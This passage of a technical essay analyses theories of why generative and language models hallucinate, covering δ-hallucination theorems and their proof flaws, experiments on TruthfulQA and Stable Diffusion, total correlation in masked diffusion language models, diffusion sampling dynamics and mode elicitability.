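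Bishop's second example is a robot arm with two links, of lengths 0.8 and 0.2. The network receives a target position for the tip of the arm and has to find the joint angles. The arm can reach many positions in two ways, with its elbow up or down. For example, it can reach a target 0.917 from the base, in a direction of 40°, with a shoulder angle of about 51° and an elbow angle of 120°, or with angles of about 29° and 240°. The averages are 40° and 180°, which make the arm straight. The tip then lies in the right direction but is 1.0 from the base, which is 0.083 too far. The network in the experiment made this mistake where two solutions existed, putting the tip at the outer edge of the arm's reach. The root-mean-square error over 1,000 test positions was 0.0578.

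Bishop's remedy was a network that predicts a distribution by outputting the weights, centres and widths of several bell curves. It reduced the positioning error to 0.0053. This network also learns by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the density it assigns to the training targets. Its user can choose the centre of the most heavily weighted curve as the output. Choosing the mean of the predicted distribution instead would bring back the old error.

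### The best guess between two states

Liu, Hu and colleagues extend this observation to generative models in general. They work with δ-hallucinations, outputs whose probability or density is at most δ under every latent state.

Suppose a question has two equally likely states. In one, the answers follow a Gaussian distribution with mean −3 and variance 1, written N(−3, 1). In the other, they follow N(3, 1). The overall mean is 0, so 0 is the optimal point prediction under squared error.

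| Answer | Expected squared error | Density under N(−3, 1) | Density under N(3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| 0.3 | 10.09 | 0.0017 | 0.0104 |
| 3 | 19 | 0.000000006 | 0.399 |

The loss of 10 is the squared distance from 0 to either centre, which is 9, plus the variance of 1 within each state. Answering 3 has an expected loss of 1 if the second state is real and 37 if the first is, which averages 19. So the answer a person would find most natural has nearly twice the loss of one that hardly anyone would give. Drawing an answer at random from the true distribution has an even higher expected loss, 20.

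At a threshold of δ = 0.01, the optimal answer is a δ-hallucination. An estimator with unlimited data, or even exact knowledge of the true distribution, would still give it. Many other losses lead to the same answer, because the mean is optimal for the whole family of losses in Savage's result. Absolute error also selects 0 here because 0 is the median.

Liu, Hu and colleagues use two pictures of animals to illustrate what people want. One scores 90% as a cat and 10% as a dog, while the other scores 70% as each. They prefer the first picture because it scores 90% as one animal, even though the second has a higher average. Squared error has no term that rewards a picture for clearly resembling one animal.

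The effect depends on how far apart the states are. If their centres were −2 and 2, the density at 0 would be 0.054 under each, well above the threshold. The effect also depends on the threshold, since in the table an answer of 0.3 just passes at δ = 0.01, with an expected loss only 0.09 above the minimum.

### The existence proofs

The paper's first theorem states that, for any input, there are infinitely many distributions of answers for which the optimal estimator under squared error δ-hallucinates. The proof constructs them. It begins with N − 1 Gaussian states whose centres are so far from 0 that each has a density of at most δ there. If state i has probability pᵢ and centre μᵢ, the proof then places the centre of the last state at

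μ_N = −Σ (pᵢ/p_N) μᵢ, summing over the other states.

This makes the overall mean 0, so the optimal estimator outputs 0. The final state must also have a density of at most δ at 0, which Liu, Hu and colleagues ensure by spreading its distribution thinly enough that the density does not exceed δ anywhere.

The printed proof confuses a covariance matrix with its inverse, which makes the final state narrow when it should be wide. In one dimension with δ = 0.01, the state's variance is 1/10,000 instead of 10,000. The error matters when the other centres already balance, because the final state is then centred on 0 and the optimal answer is that state's most likely value. Setting the covariance to δ^(−2/d) times the identity matrix, where d is the number of dimensions, fixes the proof.

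In the repaired proof, the final state's density is below δ everywhere, so even its most typical outputs do not count as plausible under it. The construction also works for N = 1, where there is only one kind of correct answer and the estimator outputs its exact centre. The implausibility therefore comes from the familiar problem with fixed density thresholds, not from averaging. The example with centres at −3 and 3 avoids this problem because each state has a peak density of 0.399, so it is better evidence for the paper's main idea than the general proof.

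A second theorem shows that nearly optimal estimators, whose output is within a distance ε of the optimal one, also δ-hallucinate for infinitely many distributions. The proof moves the centres further out, to at least √(−2 ln δ) + ε from 0, which is about 4.03 for δ = 0.01 and ε = 1. It then pairs the states so that their weighted centres cancel. (The printed indices are off by one, and state i should be paired with state N + 1 − i.)

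This theorem answers the objection that real models never reach the exact minimum. Under squared error, an output is within ε of the optimal output exactly when its expected loss is within ε² of the minimum for that input. However, a low average loss over all inputs does not guarantee that outputs are this close to optimal for rare questions.

Liu, Hu and colleagues' third theorem states that an estimator can δ-hallucinate even when the user gives a hint that removes the ambiguity, such as adding "dog" to a request for a picture of an animal. They represent a hint as a small change to the input, after which the true distribution of answers is that of a single state. The theorem assumes that the estimator has a fixed Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If no hint is larger than B, a hint can move the output by at most L × B. The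 proof then applies the second theorem with ε = L × B.

For example, suppose L = 10, the hints have size 0.1, and the states are N(−5, 1) and N(5, 1). Without a hint, the estimator outputs 0. A hint towards the second state can raise the output to 1 at most, where the density under that state is only 0.00013. Given the same hint, an optimal estimator with no smoothness limit would answer 5, the mean of the second state. The expected loss of that answer is 1, compared with 17 for an answer of 1.

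So in this theorem the implausible output comes from the smoothness condition, and minimising the loss would move the output towards a plausible answer. If the two hints change the input in opposite directions, the hinted inputs are 0.2 apart, and an estimator with L = 50 could give the optimal answer to both. The proof also assumes that the estimator is optimal on the question without a hint. A smooth estimator trained on all three questions might sacrifice accuracy on that question if one of the hinted questions were much more common.

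### A lower bound on the hallucination rate

Existence proofs do not show how common such questions are, so Liu, Hu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that the optimal estimator δ-hallucinates. They treat the centre μᵢ of each state as a random variable with variance σᵢ, and assume that the centres are independent and all have the same expected value μ₀.

The bound also needs a measure of how far plausible answers extend from the centre of a state. Let r be a radius large enough that, for every state, the ball of that radius around its centre contains all outputs with a density above δ. Then define

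d = √(Σ pⱼ²σⱼ),  θᵢ(α) = (αd + r)²/σᵢ,  Kᵢ = (E[(μᵢ − μ₀)²])² / E[(μᵢ − μ₀)⁴].

Here d is the standard deviation of the optimal estimator's output. The theorem requires each state to have some α above 1 for which θᵢ(α) ≤ 1. Let Pᵢ be the largest value of (1 − 1/α²)(1 − θᵢ(α))² over such α. The hallucination probability is supposed to exceed the product of PᵢKᵢ over all states.

This probability is taken over random draws of the centres, which amounts to a population of different questions. A bound of 10% would mean that the estimator hallucinates on at least one question in ten. The probability does not describe repeated replies to one question, because fixing the question fixes the centres, and the optimal estimator then always gives the same answer.

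The theorem's assumptions exclude some natural populations. Suppose each question asks for a number whose square is n, where n is a random positive number and both roots are equally common answers. The centres √n and −√n determine each other, so they are not independent and the theorem does not apply. The optimal estimator still answers 0 to every question, which is always wrong.

The proof combines two standard inequalities. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity is far from its mean, so the estimator's output is within αd of μ₀ with probability at least 1 − 1/α². The Paley–Zygmund inequality gives a minimum probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds a given fraction of its mean. It implies that the centre μᵢ is at least αd + r away from μ₀ with probability at least (1 − θᵢ)²Kᵢ. If both events occur, the output is at least r away from μᵢ, so it is not plausible under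 state i. The proof multiplies the two probabilities for each state, then multiplies these products across all the states.

A small example shows how weak the bound is. Two equally weighted states have centres that are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the plausible regions are so small that r is practically zero. Half the time the centres coincide, and the estimator outputs their common value. Otherwise it outputs 0, which is a hallucination, so the true hallucination rate is 1/2.

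For the bound, σᵢ = 1, Kᵢ = 1 and d = √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.707, so θᵢ(α) = α²/2. The expression (1 − 1/α²)(1 − α²/2)² has a maximum of about 0.0284, at α² ≈ 1.28. Multiplying the values for the two states gives a bound of about 0.0008, roughly 600 times smaller than the true rate. With ten equally weighted states of the same kind, the estimator hallucinates unless all ten centres coincide. The true rate is then 99.8%, while the bound falls to about 0.002%. Liu, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose, although they call it a "high probability lower bound" in the abstract.

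The proof also has a gap. It multiplies probabilities as if the events were independent, but the estimator's output is an average that includes μᵢ, so a μᵢ far from μ₀ pulls the output with it. Suppose each of two equally weighted centres is independently 0 with probability 3/4, and 2 or −2 with probability 1/8 each. The output is within 0.8 of zero with probability 0.594, and the first centre is at least 0.8 from zero with probability 0.25. The product is 0.148, but the events occur together only if one centre is 2 and the other is −2, which has a probability of 0.031.

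The same problem arises when the proof multiplies probabilities across states, because the states share one estimator. With centres at 1 or −1, the output misses the first centre exactly when it misses the second, so the probability of missing both is 1/2 rather than 1/4. Here the dependence helps the theorem, but independent centres do not guarantee that it always will. The bound holds in both examples and may well be true in general, but the proof does not establish it. The existence theorems do not rely on this step.

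### Coins, common misconceptions and pictures of pets

Liu, Hu and colleagues also report three experiments. In the first, they created sets of 4, 6 or 10 coins, each with its own probability of landing heads, and repeatedly flipped some of them. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, to predict the total number of heads from the labels of the flipped coins. The training data came from 20,000 to 40,000 flips. As the training loss fell, the probability of the model's predictions given the flipped coins did not rise or fall with it. They take this as support for the first theorem.

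However, the totals do not have separate modes. The number of heads from any fixed set of independent coins has a single peak, or two equal peaks next to each other, within one of the mean, so an average cannot fall into a gap between two kinds of correct answer. Suppose two coins land heads with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. The totals 0, 1 and 2 then have probabilities of 0.12, 0.46 and 0.42. The mean is 1.3, and the nearest whole number, 1, is the most likely total.

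A good model would also be expected to produce a flat curve. If a model knows these probabilities exactly and samples from them, the average probability of its answers is 0.12² + 0.46² + 0.42² = 0.40. If it always picks the likeliest total, the average is 0.46. Further training cannot raise the average above 0.46, because the coins are unpredictable.

In the second experiment, Liu, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 600 question–answer pairs. Three other models had generated these as 300 open-ended questions with two possible answers each. They trained the Qwen models for two, three or four epochs (passes through the data) and ran the training twice with different random seeds. They then measured how closely the models' answers to a different set of questions resembled common wrong answers.

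| Model and seed | Before fine-tuning | 2 epochs | 3 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B, seed 1 | 0.1975 | 0.2338 | 0.2338 | 0.2450 |
| 1.8B, seed 2 | 0.1975 | 0.2431 | 0.2486 | 0.2539 |
| 7B, seed 1 | 0.1868 | 0.2043 | 0.2123 | 0.2173 |
| 7B, seed 2 | 0.1868 | 0.1997 | 0.2028 | 0.2099 |

The resemblance rose in all four runs, and more than half of the rise came in the first two epochs. But the wrong answers come from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test that targets a different problem. Its 817 questions were written to elicit "imitative falsehoods", false answers with a high likelihood under the training distribution. For instance, the largest version of the language model GPT-3 answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. That answer is a popular superstition, so it resembles the common mistake of answering 81 when asked for a number whose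 square is 9, and has little in common with the blend 0.6.

The measure of resemblance is also problematic because it does not account for meaning. It comes from Python's *difflib*, a tool for comparing sequences, and equals 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total length of both texts. One false reference answer in Lin and colleagues' test is "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis." The true reference answer, "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot," has a resemblance of 0.52 to it, while the false reply "Arthritis." has a resemblance of only 0.26.

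The length of a reply also affects its score. A 540-character reply that contains a 60-character false reference answer can score at most 0.20, while a 420-character reply that contains the same answer can score up to 0.25. The scores could therefore have risen by as much as they did even if fine-tuning had only taught the models to write shorter replies.

Lin and colleagues also tried text similarity, but they subtracted a reply's similarity to the closest false answer from its similarity to the closest true one. They got better results from a language model trained on human judgements, which matched human judgements about 90–96% of the time for their main models. The Qwen experiment measured only similarity to false answers, so it cannot show whether the replies also moved closer to true ones.

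The fine-tuned models were also not optimal estimators for the test questions, because they had reduced their loss on 600 pairs about other matters. One could test whether having two answers per question caused the rise in resemblance by fine-tuning a second copy of each model on the same questions with only one answer each. If the resemblance rose just as much, the second answer could not explain the rise.

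The third experiment used 5,558 photographs of cats and 5,139 of dogs from the Animal Faces-HQ dataset. Liu, Hu and colleagues used the model CLIP to convert each picture into a list of numbers representing its content, and fitted a distribution to 80% of the pictures of each animal. They used the other 20% to set a threshold that 90% of real pictures passed. A generated picture counted as a hallucination if it fell below the threshold for both cats and dogs. As they fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the photographs, its training loss fell, but the hallucination rate fluctuated and did not settle at zero.

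Even a perfect generator would have a hallucination rate above zero on this test, because about 10% of real cat pictures fail the threshold for cats and about 10% of real dog pictures fail the one for dogs. (The generator's rate would be a little lower than 10% if some of these pictures passed the threshold for the other animal.) Good pictures can also fail for reasons unrelated to blending. One prompt asked for a fluffy cat sitting on a sofa, but the reference photographs show animal faces. Another asked for "a cute pet animal", so a flawless picture of a rabbit would probably count as a hallucination.

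This experiment comes closest to the theory, since it has two distinct kinds of answer and a region for each. Yet the rejected pictures could lie anywhere outside the two regions, not necessarily between cats and dogs. Hallucinations also persisted when the prompt named a cat or a dog, even though an optimal estimator would then have no reason to mix the two animals. A more direct test would train another copy of the generator on cats alone and compare the rejection rates for pictures of cats. Stable Diffusion is also a diffusion model, so its use of squared error in training does not mean that its finished pictures are averages.

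### Larger models and more data

Liu, Hu and colleagues conclude that no amount of data or model capacity can eliminate hallucinations. This is correct for an estimator that outputs the mean, and more data can even make it more likely to hallucinate. In the earlier example with states N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), an estimator that outputs the average of its training answers hallucinates at δ = 0.01 if that average lies between about −0.28 and 0.28. The probability of this is about 22% with ten training answers, 63% with 100 and more than 99% with 1,000. A small sample often contains a larger share of answers from one state, which moves the average towards a plausible value, and this imbalance tends to shrink as the sample grows.

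*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that with enough good data and an appropriate algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can become negligible, whatever the distribution of inputs. The two results are compatible because the algorithm can give one acceptable answer to each input instead of averaging. That paper attributes any practical problem with hallucinations to the data or the algorithm. By its standard, averaging incompatible answers is a fault of the algorithm, which more data alone would not correct.

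Scale can also increase errors without any blending. Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful on their questions. In the GPT-Neo/J family, for example, the smallest model answered 43.6% of the questions truthfully and the largest 26.8%. When they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better, which supports their explanation that larger models had learned human misconceptions more accurately. These models dated from 2021 or earlier. For some models released later that year, with different training methods or more carefully filtered data, truthfulness rose again at the largest sizes. The results support the broad claim that a lower loss can bring more false answers, but the cause here is false text in the training data.

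Liu, Hu and colleagues recommend training objectives that make a model commit to one plausible answer. In the example with two Gaussian states, the model would then output −3 or 3 instead of 0, which would no longer be a δ-hallucination. If only one state were real and the input did not reveal which, the answer would still come from the wrong state half the time. Some errors of this sort are unavoidable under any loss. For image reconstruction, which recovers a picture from incomplete or noisy measurements, *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) derives limits on hallucination that apply to every method and worsen as noise increases.

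## The view that a correctly learned distribution produces none

A language model can give one answer, rather than a blend of several, without any change to its loss. A model that reaches the minimum cross-entropy has learned the true conditional distribution, so its sampled answers to the number question are 3 or −3, never 0.6. On this view, Liu, Hu and colleagues have described a fault of point predictions under squared error.

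The argument covers every definition that counts an output as a hallucination when it falls in a fixed set H. A sample from the true distribution p falls in H with probability p(H), which is also how often real outcomes do. If H contains everything outside the support of p, this probability is zero. If H contains everything outside a region that holds 95% of the probability, it is 5%, for samples and real answers alike. In the earlier example with states N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), the optimal point prediction is a δ-hallucination at δ = 0.01, but only about 0.6% of samples from the true distribution are δ-hallucinations. The expected squared error of those samples is twice that of the point prediction.

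### The cross-entropy extension

Liu, Hu and colleagues say that all their results hold under cross-entropy. In the same remark, they note that the optimum under this loss is the true conditional distribution, which is where the reply starts. In the appendix, they prove only one theorem for this loss, that δ-hallucinations exist under cross-entropy.

The proof represents each training answer as a list with a 1 for the option that occurred and a 0 for every other option. If the only options are 3 and −3, and they are equally common, the lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1). By Gibbs' inequality, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the mean of the lists, (½, ½). With N equally common options, this prediction gives each a probability of 1/N. The proof treats this list of probabilities as the model's output. It gives each latent state a Gaussian distribution over lists, centred on the list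 for one option, and shows that if the Gaussians are narrow enough, the optimal prediction has a low density under all of them.

With two options and a variance of 0.04, for instance, the density at (½, ½) is 0.0077 under each state, which is below a threshold of 0.01. (The printed condition would allow a variance of up to 0.054, where the density is 0.029 and the proof fails, but a smaller variance repairs it. The Gaussians also produce lists with entries below 0 or above 1, which are not probabilities.)

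Sampling turns the list (½, ½) into 3 or −3, so no user sees the list itself. The lists for 3 and −3 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the centres of the two Gaussians, where the density reaches its maximum of 3.98. The user therefore receives the most plausible answers in the theorem's own construction.

The theorem does show that a statement of uncertainty doesn't look like a statement of certainty. The same test would classify a forecast of a 50% chance of rain as a hallucination, because every day turns out either wet or dry. The result would matter for a system that averaged the options, weighted by their probabilities, since ½ × 3 + ½ × (−3) = 0, but standard decoding rules pick one option.

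The appendix does not extend the theorems on nearly optimal estimators and on hints, or the lower bound on the hallucination rate. The original proofs of those two theorems move the centres of the states as far out as needed, but the lists for two different options are always √2 apart, so those proofs don't carry over as they stand.

### Why exact next-token probabilities never leave the support

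This view has a short proof for models that generate one token at a time. Suppose that texts have a maximum length, that each ends with an end-of-text token, and that the model gives every next token its true probability after any beginning that can occur. Then every text the model produces has a positive true probability, whether it samples or decodes greedily.

The proof goes token by token. The empty text has probability 1. Whenever the text so far has positive probability, the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive. Sampling never draws a token with zero probability, and greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so both methods choose a token with positive probability. The probability of the longer text is the product of that token's probability and the probability of the text so far, so it is positive too. The same step applies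 to each token up to the end token, so the complete output has positive probability.

The same reasoning applies to lowering the temperature and to discarding unlikely tokens before sampling, because neither can give a zero-probability token a chance of being chosen. Only plain sampling also reproduces the true frequencies. If a sentence ends in "New York" half the time and "San Francisco" the other half, the model first draws "New" or "San", and the second word is then certain.

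Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, tested models on artificial languages with known supports. They define the sequence error rate as the probability that a model produces a text outside the support. After training on 990,000 texts per language, transformers that wrote one token at a time produced no such texts in samples of 2,000.

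Models of human language do not meet the condition exactly, and small errors add up. If a model gives impossible tokens a combined probability of 0.0001 at each step, about 9.5% of its 1,000-token texts contain at least one. Later errors may also be worse than the first. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a model conditions on its own earlier output, so an early error changes the context of every later prediction. An impossible beginning never occurs in the true distribution, so the way a model continues it does not affect the expected loss, and even a perfect minimiser could continue it in any way.

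### Positions filled independently

The proof depends on the model choosing each token based on the previous ones. Suppose instead that a model fills both positions of the city name at once and draws each word independently. The true probabilities are one half each for "New" and "San" in the first position, and one half each for "York" and "Francisco" in the second. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has the lowest possible cross-entropy at each position, 1 bit (0.693 nats). But it produces all four combinations equally often, so half of its outputs are "New Francisco" or "San York".

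*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) splits the error of such a model into two parts. Let P be the true joint distribution of k tokens, Pᵢ the true distribution at position i, and qᵢ the model's prediction there. With H for entropy and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P ‖ q₁ × … × q_k) = [Σ H(Pᵢ) − H(P)] + Σ KL(Pᵢ ‖ qᵢ).

Training can reduce the last sum to zero. The bracketed term, known as the total correlation, depends only on the true distribution and measures the dependence between positions that is lost when each is chosen independently. In the example, each position has 1 bit of entropy and the pair also has 1 bit, so the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

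This is an approximation error, one of the three sources of error described earlier. The loss is strictly proper, but the model cannot express the true distribution. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* that even a network with infinite capacity would have this error if its output had to treat the positions as independent.

The total correlation also limits how often such a model can leave the support. If it is C bits and every position's prediction is exact, the concavity of the logarithm implies that at least a fraction 2^(−C) of the outputs stay in the support. For C = 1 this is one half, the same fraction as in the example. The total correlation can be positive even when every output is in the support, as it would be if all four combinations were real places but "New York" and "San Francisco" were the most common.

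Choosing the most likely word at each position doesn't help either. Suppose the answer is "New York" with probability 40%, "San Francisco" with 30% and "San Diego" with 30%. The most likely first word is "San", at 60%, and the most likely second word is "York", at 40%. Choosing these words always gives "San York", which is never correct. "San York" is also the most common output when the model samples the positions independently, at 24%.

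### Language models that fill several tokens at once

Masked diffusion language models start with a row of blanks, predict a distribution for every blank, fill some of them, and repeat until none are left. Filling several blanks per step makes generation fast, but the models usually draw the tokens within a step independently of one another.

Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025) prove in *ParallelBench* that the output distribution diverges from the true one by at least the expected total correlation of the tokens filled together, summed over all steps. A model with exact predictions attains this bound. The bound is zero if the model fills one token per step, and with the best possible grouping of tokens, adding steps never raises it.

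They work out the consequences for simple operations on lists, such as shuffling six items, where any order is correct as long as each item appears once. A perfect model that fills all six positions at once succeeds with probability 6!/6⁶, or 1.5%. With two positions per step, it succeeds with probability 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 31%, and with one position per step it always succeeds. As the list grows, the success rate tends to zero even with two positions per step.

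Kang and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, LLaDA 1.5, on two tasks about a queue of customers to separate lost dependency from poor learning. The first task, replacing the customer at a given place, has one correct answer, so its total correlation is zero. The second, replacing a customer chosen at random, has several correct answers. When the model filled one token at a time, its accuracy before fine-tuning was below 50% on the first task and nearly 100% on the second. After fine-tuning, it was nearly 100% on both. When the fine-tuned model filled several tokens at once, its accuracy stayed high on the first task but still fell on the second. This is good evidence that the number of correct answers, not the difficulty of the task, causes the errors.

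The same pattern appeared in Mercury, a commercial diffusion model. It reversed lists of up to 20 customers almost perfectly, but its accuracy at shuffling them dropped sharply as the lists grew. Models that write one token at a time did better at shuffling than at reversing.

The effect also shows up in ordinary text and mathematics. Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?*, estimated the total correlation of blocks of four neighbouring tokens in four models from the LLaDA and Dream families. They summed the entropies of the four separate predictions and subtracted an estimate of the joint entropy, which they obtained by revealing the block one token at a time in 64 random orders. The average total correlation was between 0.5 and 1.8 bits when the models could see text on both sides of the block, and between 2.5 and 5.5 bits when everything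 after the block was blank too.

These figures describe the models' own distributions and cannot be converted directly into error rates. With a total correlation of 5.5 bits, up to 98% of outputs could fall outside the support, but it is also possible that none do. The estimates also assume that a model's predictions in different orders fit a single joint distribution, which was least true of the instruction-tuned version of Dream.

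Li and colleagues instead measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Dream solved 71% with 256 steps but only 34% with 64. When they added a small layer that models how the tokens depend on each other, and left the rest of the network unchanged, accuracy with 64 steps rose to 56%. Part of this gain may come from the layer's extra training on questions and solutions, because accuracy with 256 steps also rose, by about 3 points. LLaDA's accuracy fell from 71% to 32%, and the extra layer raised it to only 35%.

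A low average loss can hide these errors. Feng and colleagues measured both perplexity, an exponential function of the average loss per token, and the sequence error rate. On artificial languages with texts of up to 512 tokens, masked diffusion models matched the perplexity of token-by-token models in about 64 steps, but still had a higher sequence error rate with 2,048 steps. The researchers also showed theoretically that, for any language in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, the number of steps needed for near-optimal perplexity does not grow with the length of the text. For some languages, however, keeping the sequence error rate low requires a number of steps at least proportional to the length.

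More steps reduce the error. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) proves that, with perfect predictions, a divergence of ε requires on the order of 1/ε steps, so halving the error takes roughly twice as many. The error also depends on which tokens are filled together. Many decoders fill the positions where the model is most confident, which is safe when at most one position is uncertain, but in general the dependency between positions cannot be determined from their separate predictions. Asadov and colleagues compare four independent fair coins with four coins that always show exactly two heads. Each coin has a 50% chance of heads in both cases, but the total correlation is zero in the first and 1.415 bits in the second.

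High confidence can be misleading. If one random item in a list of 100 must change, each item has a 99% probability of staying the same. A decoder that at once fills every position where its confidence is above 95% with the most likely item will return the list unchanged, which is always wrong.

A decoder can instead measure the dependency between tokens. *Measured Coupling for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a decoder that checks how filling in one token would change the model's predictions for the others. It needed the fewest steps on every benchmark, but it averaged 1.1 points lower in accuracy than the method it built on.

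Diffusion language models have become much larger. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, Mercury 3, released in October 2026, is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury and produces 1,068 tokens per second. It outperforms the fast models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks, so the approach can produce good answers. However, Kang and colleagues found that standard tests of mathematics and instruction-following cover only a narrow range of dependency between tokens. A larger network can predict each position more accurately, but it does not change the total correlation of the tokens it fills in together.

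### Why squared error does not make diffusion models average

Diffusion models for images also update many values at once and minimise squared error, but they use the conditional mean only as an intermediate step and recompute it at every noise level.

Let Y be a clean image, or in the simplest case a number, and let x be Y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Write D(x, σ) for the conditional mean E[Y | x] and p_σ for the density of the noisy data. This density is an average of Gaussian densities centred on the possible values of Y. The gradient of such a density at x is the density times (Y − x)/σ². Averaging over Y and dividing by p_σ(x) gives the score function,

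∇ log p_σ(x) = (D(x, σ) − x)/σ².

The conditional mean therefore determines the score exactly. To produce a sample, the model starts with a noisy x and reduces σ while x follows the equation

dx/dσ = −σ ∇ log p_σ(x) = (x − D(x, σ))/σ.

This movement keeps the distribution of x equal to p_σ at every noise level. Adding noise spreads out the density according to the heat equation, ∂p_σ/∂σ = σ∇²p_σ. Points that move with velocity v change the density at the rate −∇·(p_σ v). Setting v = −σ ∇ log p_σ makes p_σ v equal to −σ∇p_σ, so this rate is also σ∇²p_σ. If the points follow p_σ at a large starting σ, they follow the distribution of the clean data when σ reaches zero.

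If the clean value is 3 or −3 with equal probability, the conditional mean is D(x, σ) = 3 tanh(3x/σ²). A point that starts at 1 with a noise level of 10 then moves as follows:

| Noise level σ | Current value x | Conditional mean D(x, σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 2.57 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The point first drifts towards the midpoint at 0, but it turns back as the noise falls and ends at 3. Every positive starting point ends at 3 and every negative one at −3. Only a point that starts at exactly 0 would end there, and the probability of starting there is zero.

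The result requires small steps. If the model jumped from σ = 10 to zero in a single step, x would change by −10 × (1 − 0.09)/10 and end at 0.09, the conditional mean. Taking too few steps therefore produces the average again, much as filling too many blanks at once produces "San York". Li and colleagues make the related point that continuous diffusion adjusts all the variables a little at a time, while masked diffusion has to finalise several tokens in one step.

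The proof also requires the exact score, which a trained network only approximates. Experiments that substitute the exact score can show how much of the error comes from that approximation.

### When the likeliest output is not typical

The reply is strongest for sampling. Greedy decoding also stays within the support, but its output may look nothing like a real outcome. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model has to write out 100 tosses. Heads is the most likely result of each toss, so greedy decoding writes 100 heads.

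This is also the most likely sequence, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and their combined probability is 8%. About 97% of real records have between 50 and 70 heads, so anyone who received the greedy record would have good reason to suspect that it didn't come from tossing this coin.

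Definitions based on low probability cannot detect this error. A likely region like the one Jesson and colleagues use ranks sequences by probability, so it includes 100 heads first. Any fixed threshold that excluded this sequence would also exclude every other sequence.

Results from Li and colleagues show a similar conflict between probability and typicality. They had Dream continue passages from Wikipedia and used a second language model to measure the perplexity of the continuations. With 64 steps, the perplexity was 4.66 and 52% of two-token sequences were repetitions. With 16 steps, the perplexity fell to 3.32 but the repetition rate rose to 78%. So the second model assigned higher probability to the more repetitive texts.

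### Training for the most probable answer

The training that Liu, Hu and colleagues recommend would favour high-probability answers over averages. For a finite list of options, *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* reports that zero-one loss is essentially the only loss that always selects the most probable one. On a continuous scale, no loss does this for every possible density. Heinrich's *The mode functional is not elicitable* (2014) proves this using densities with a tall spike that holds almost no probability, so a sample of any size may miss it.

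Such densities are unusual, but *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* shows that no suitable loss exists even for continuous densities with only one local peak. Given any two points in an interval, densities that peak at the first point can approximate the uniform distribution on the interval, and so can densities that peak at the second. A loss that always favoured the true peak would have to favour the first point in one case and the second in the other, so in the limit both points must have the same average loss over the interval. Since this holds for every interval that contains the two points, it follows that the loss barely depends on the guess at all, which contradicts the assumption that it favours the peak.

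The peak also cannot be learned indirectly, by training a model to predict a few other summaries of the distribution and then calculating the peak from them. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) proved this in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*.

A loss can still target an approximation of a distribution's peak, namely the midpoint of the most likely interval of a given width. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) shows that for continuous densities with a single peak, this midpoint approaches the peak as the interval shrinks. When the interval is narrow, though, most observations fall outside it and provide little information about which guess is better.

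These results limit the alternatives to learning a distribution more than the reply itself. A model that has learned the whole distribution can find its highest peak without a special loss. But a designer who wants a model of continuous data to output the exact peak directly cannot achieve this just by changing the loss for point predictions.

### Copied errors

A perfect model of human text also reproduces the mistakes in that text, such as the answer 81 in the flawed data. Greedy decoding removes this error because the answer 3 is more common, but it makes errors shared by most writers more frequent. If 60% of writers believed a misconception, sampling would repeat it 60% of the time and greedy decoding would repeat it every time.

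Whether this refutes the reply depends on how hallucination is defined. When the definition uses a separate set of valid answers, a correctly learned distribution is free of hallucinations only if the data contain no falsehoods.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors even for noise-free data. Their purpose, according to lecture notes from MIT, is to show that noise is not the only cause of hallucinations. In the notes' example of birthdays, there are 364 false dates for every true one. A model that matched the true distribution would never produce the false dates, but a real model has to infer that distribution from a limited number of texts.

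## The view that gaps in the data are the cause

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three language models what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered wrongly. GPT-5 said "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek said "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the name of an investment fund. The models had learned what the full form of an abbreviation looks like, but apparently not what this one means. Kalai and colleagues argue that many hallucinations are guesses of this kind, which fill gaps in the training data.

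### Why the best prediction is a guess

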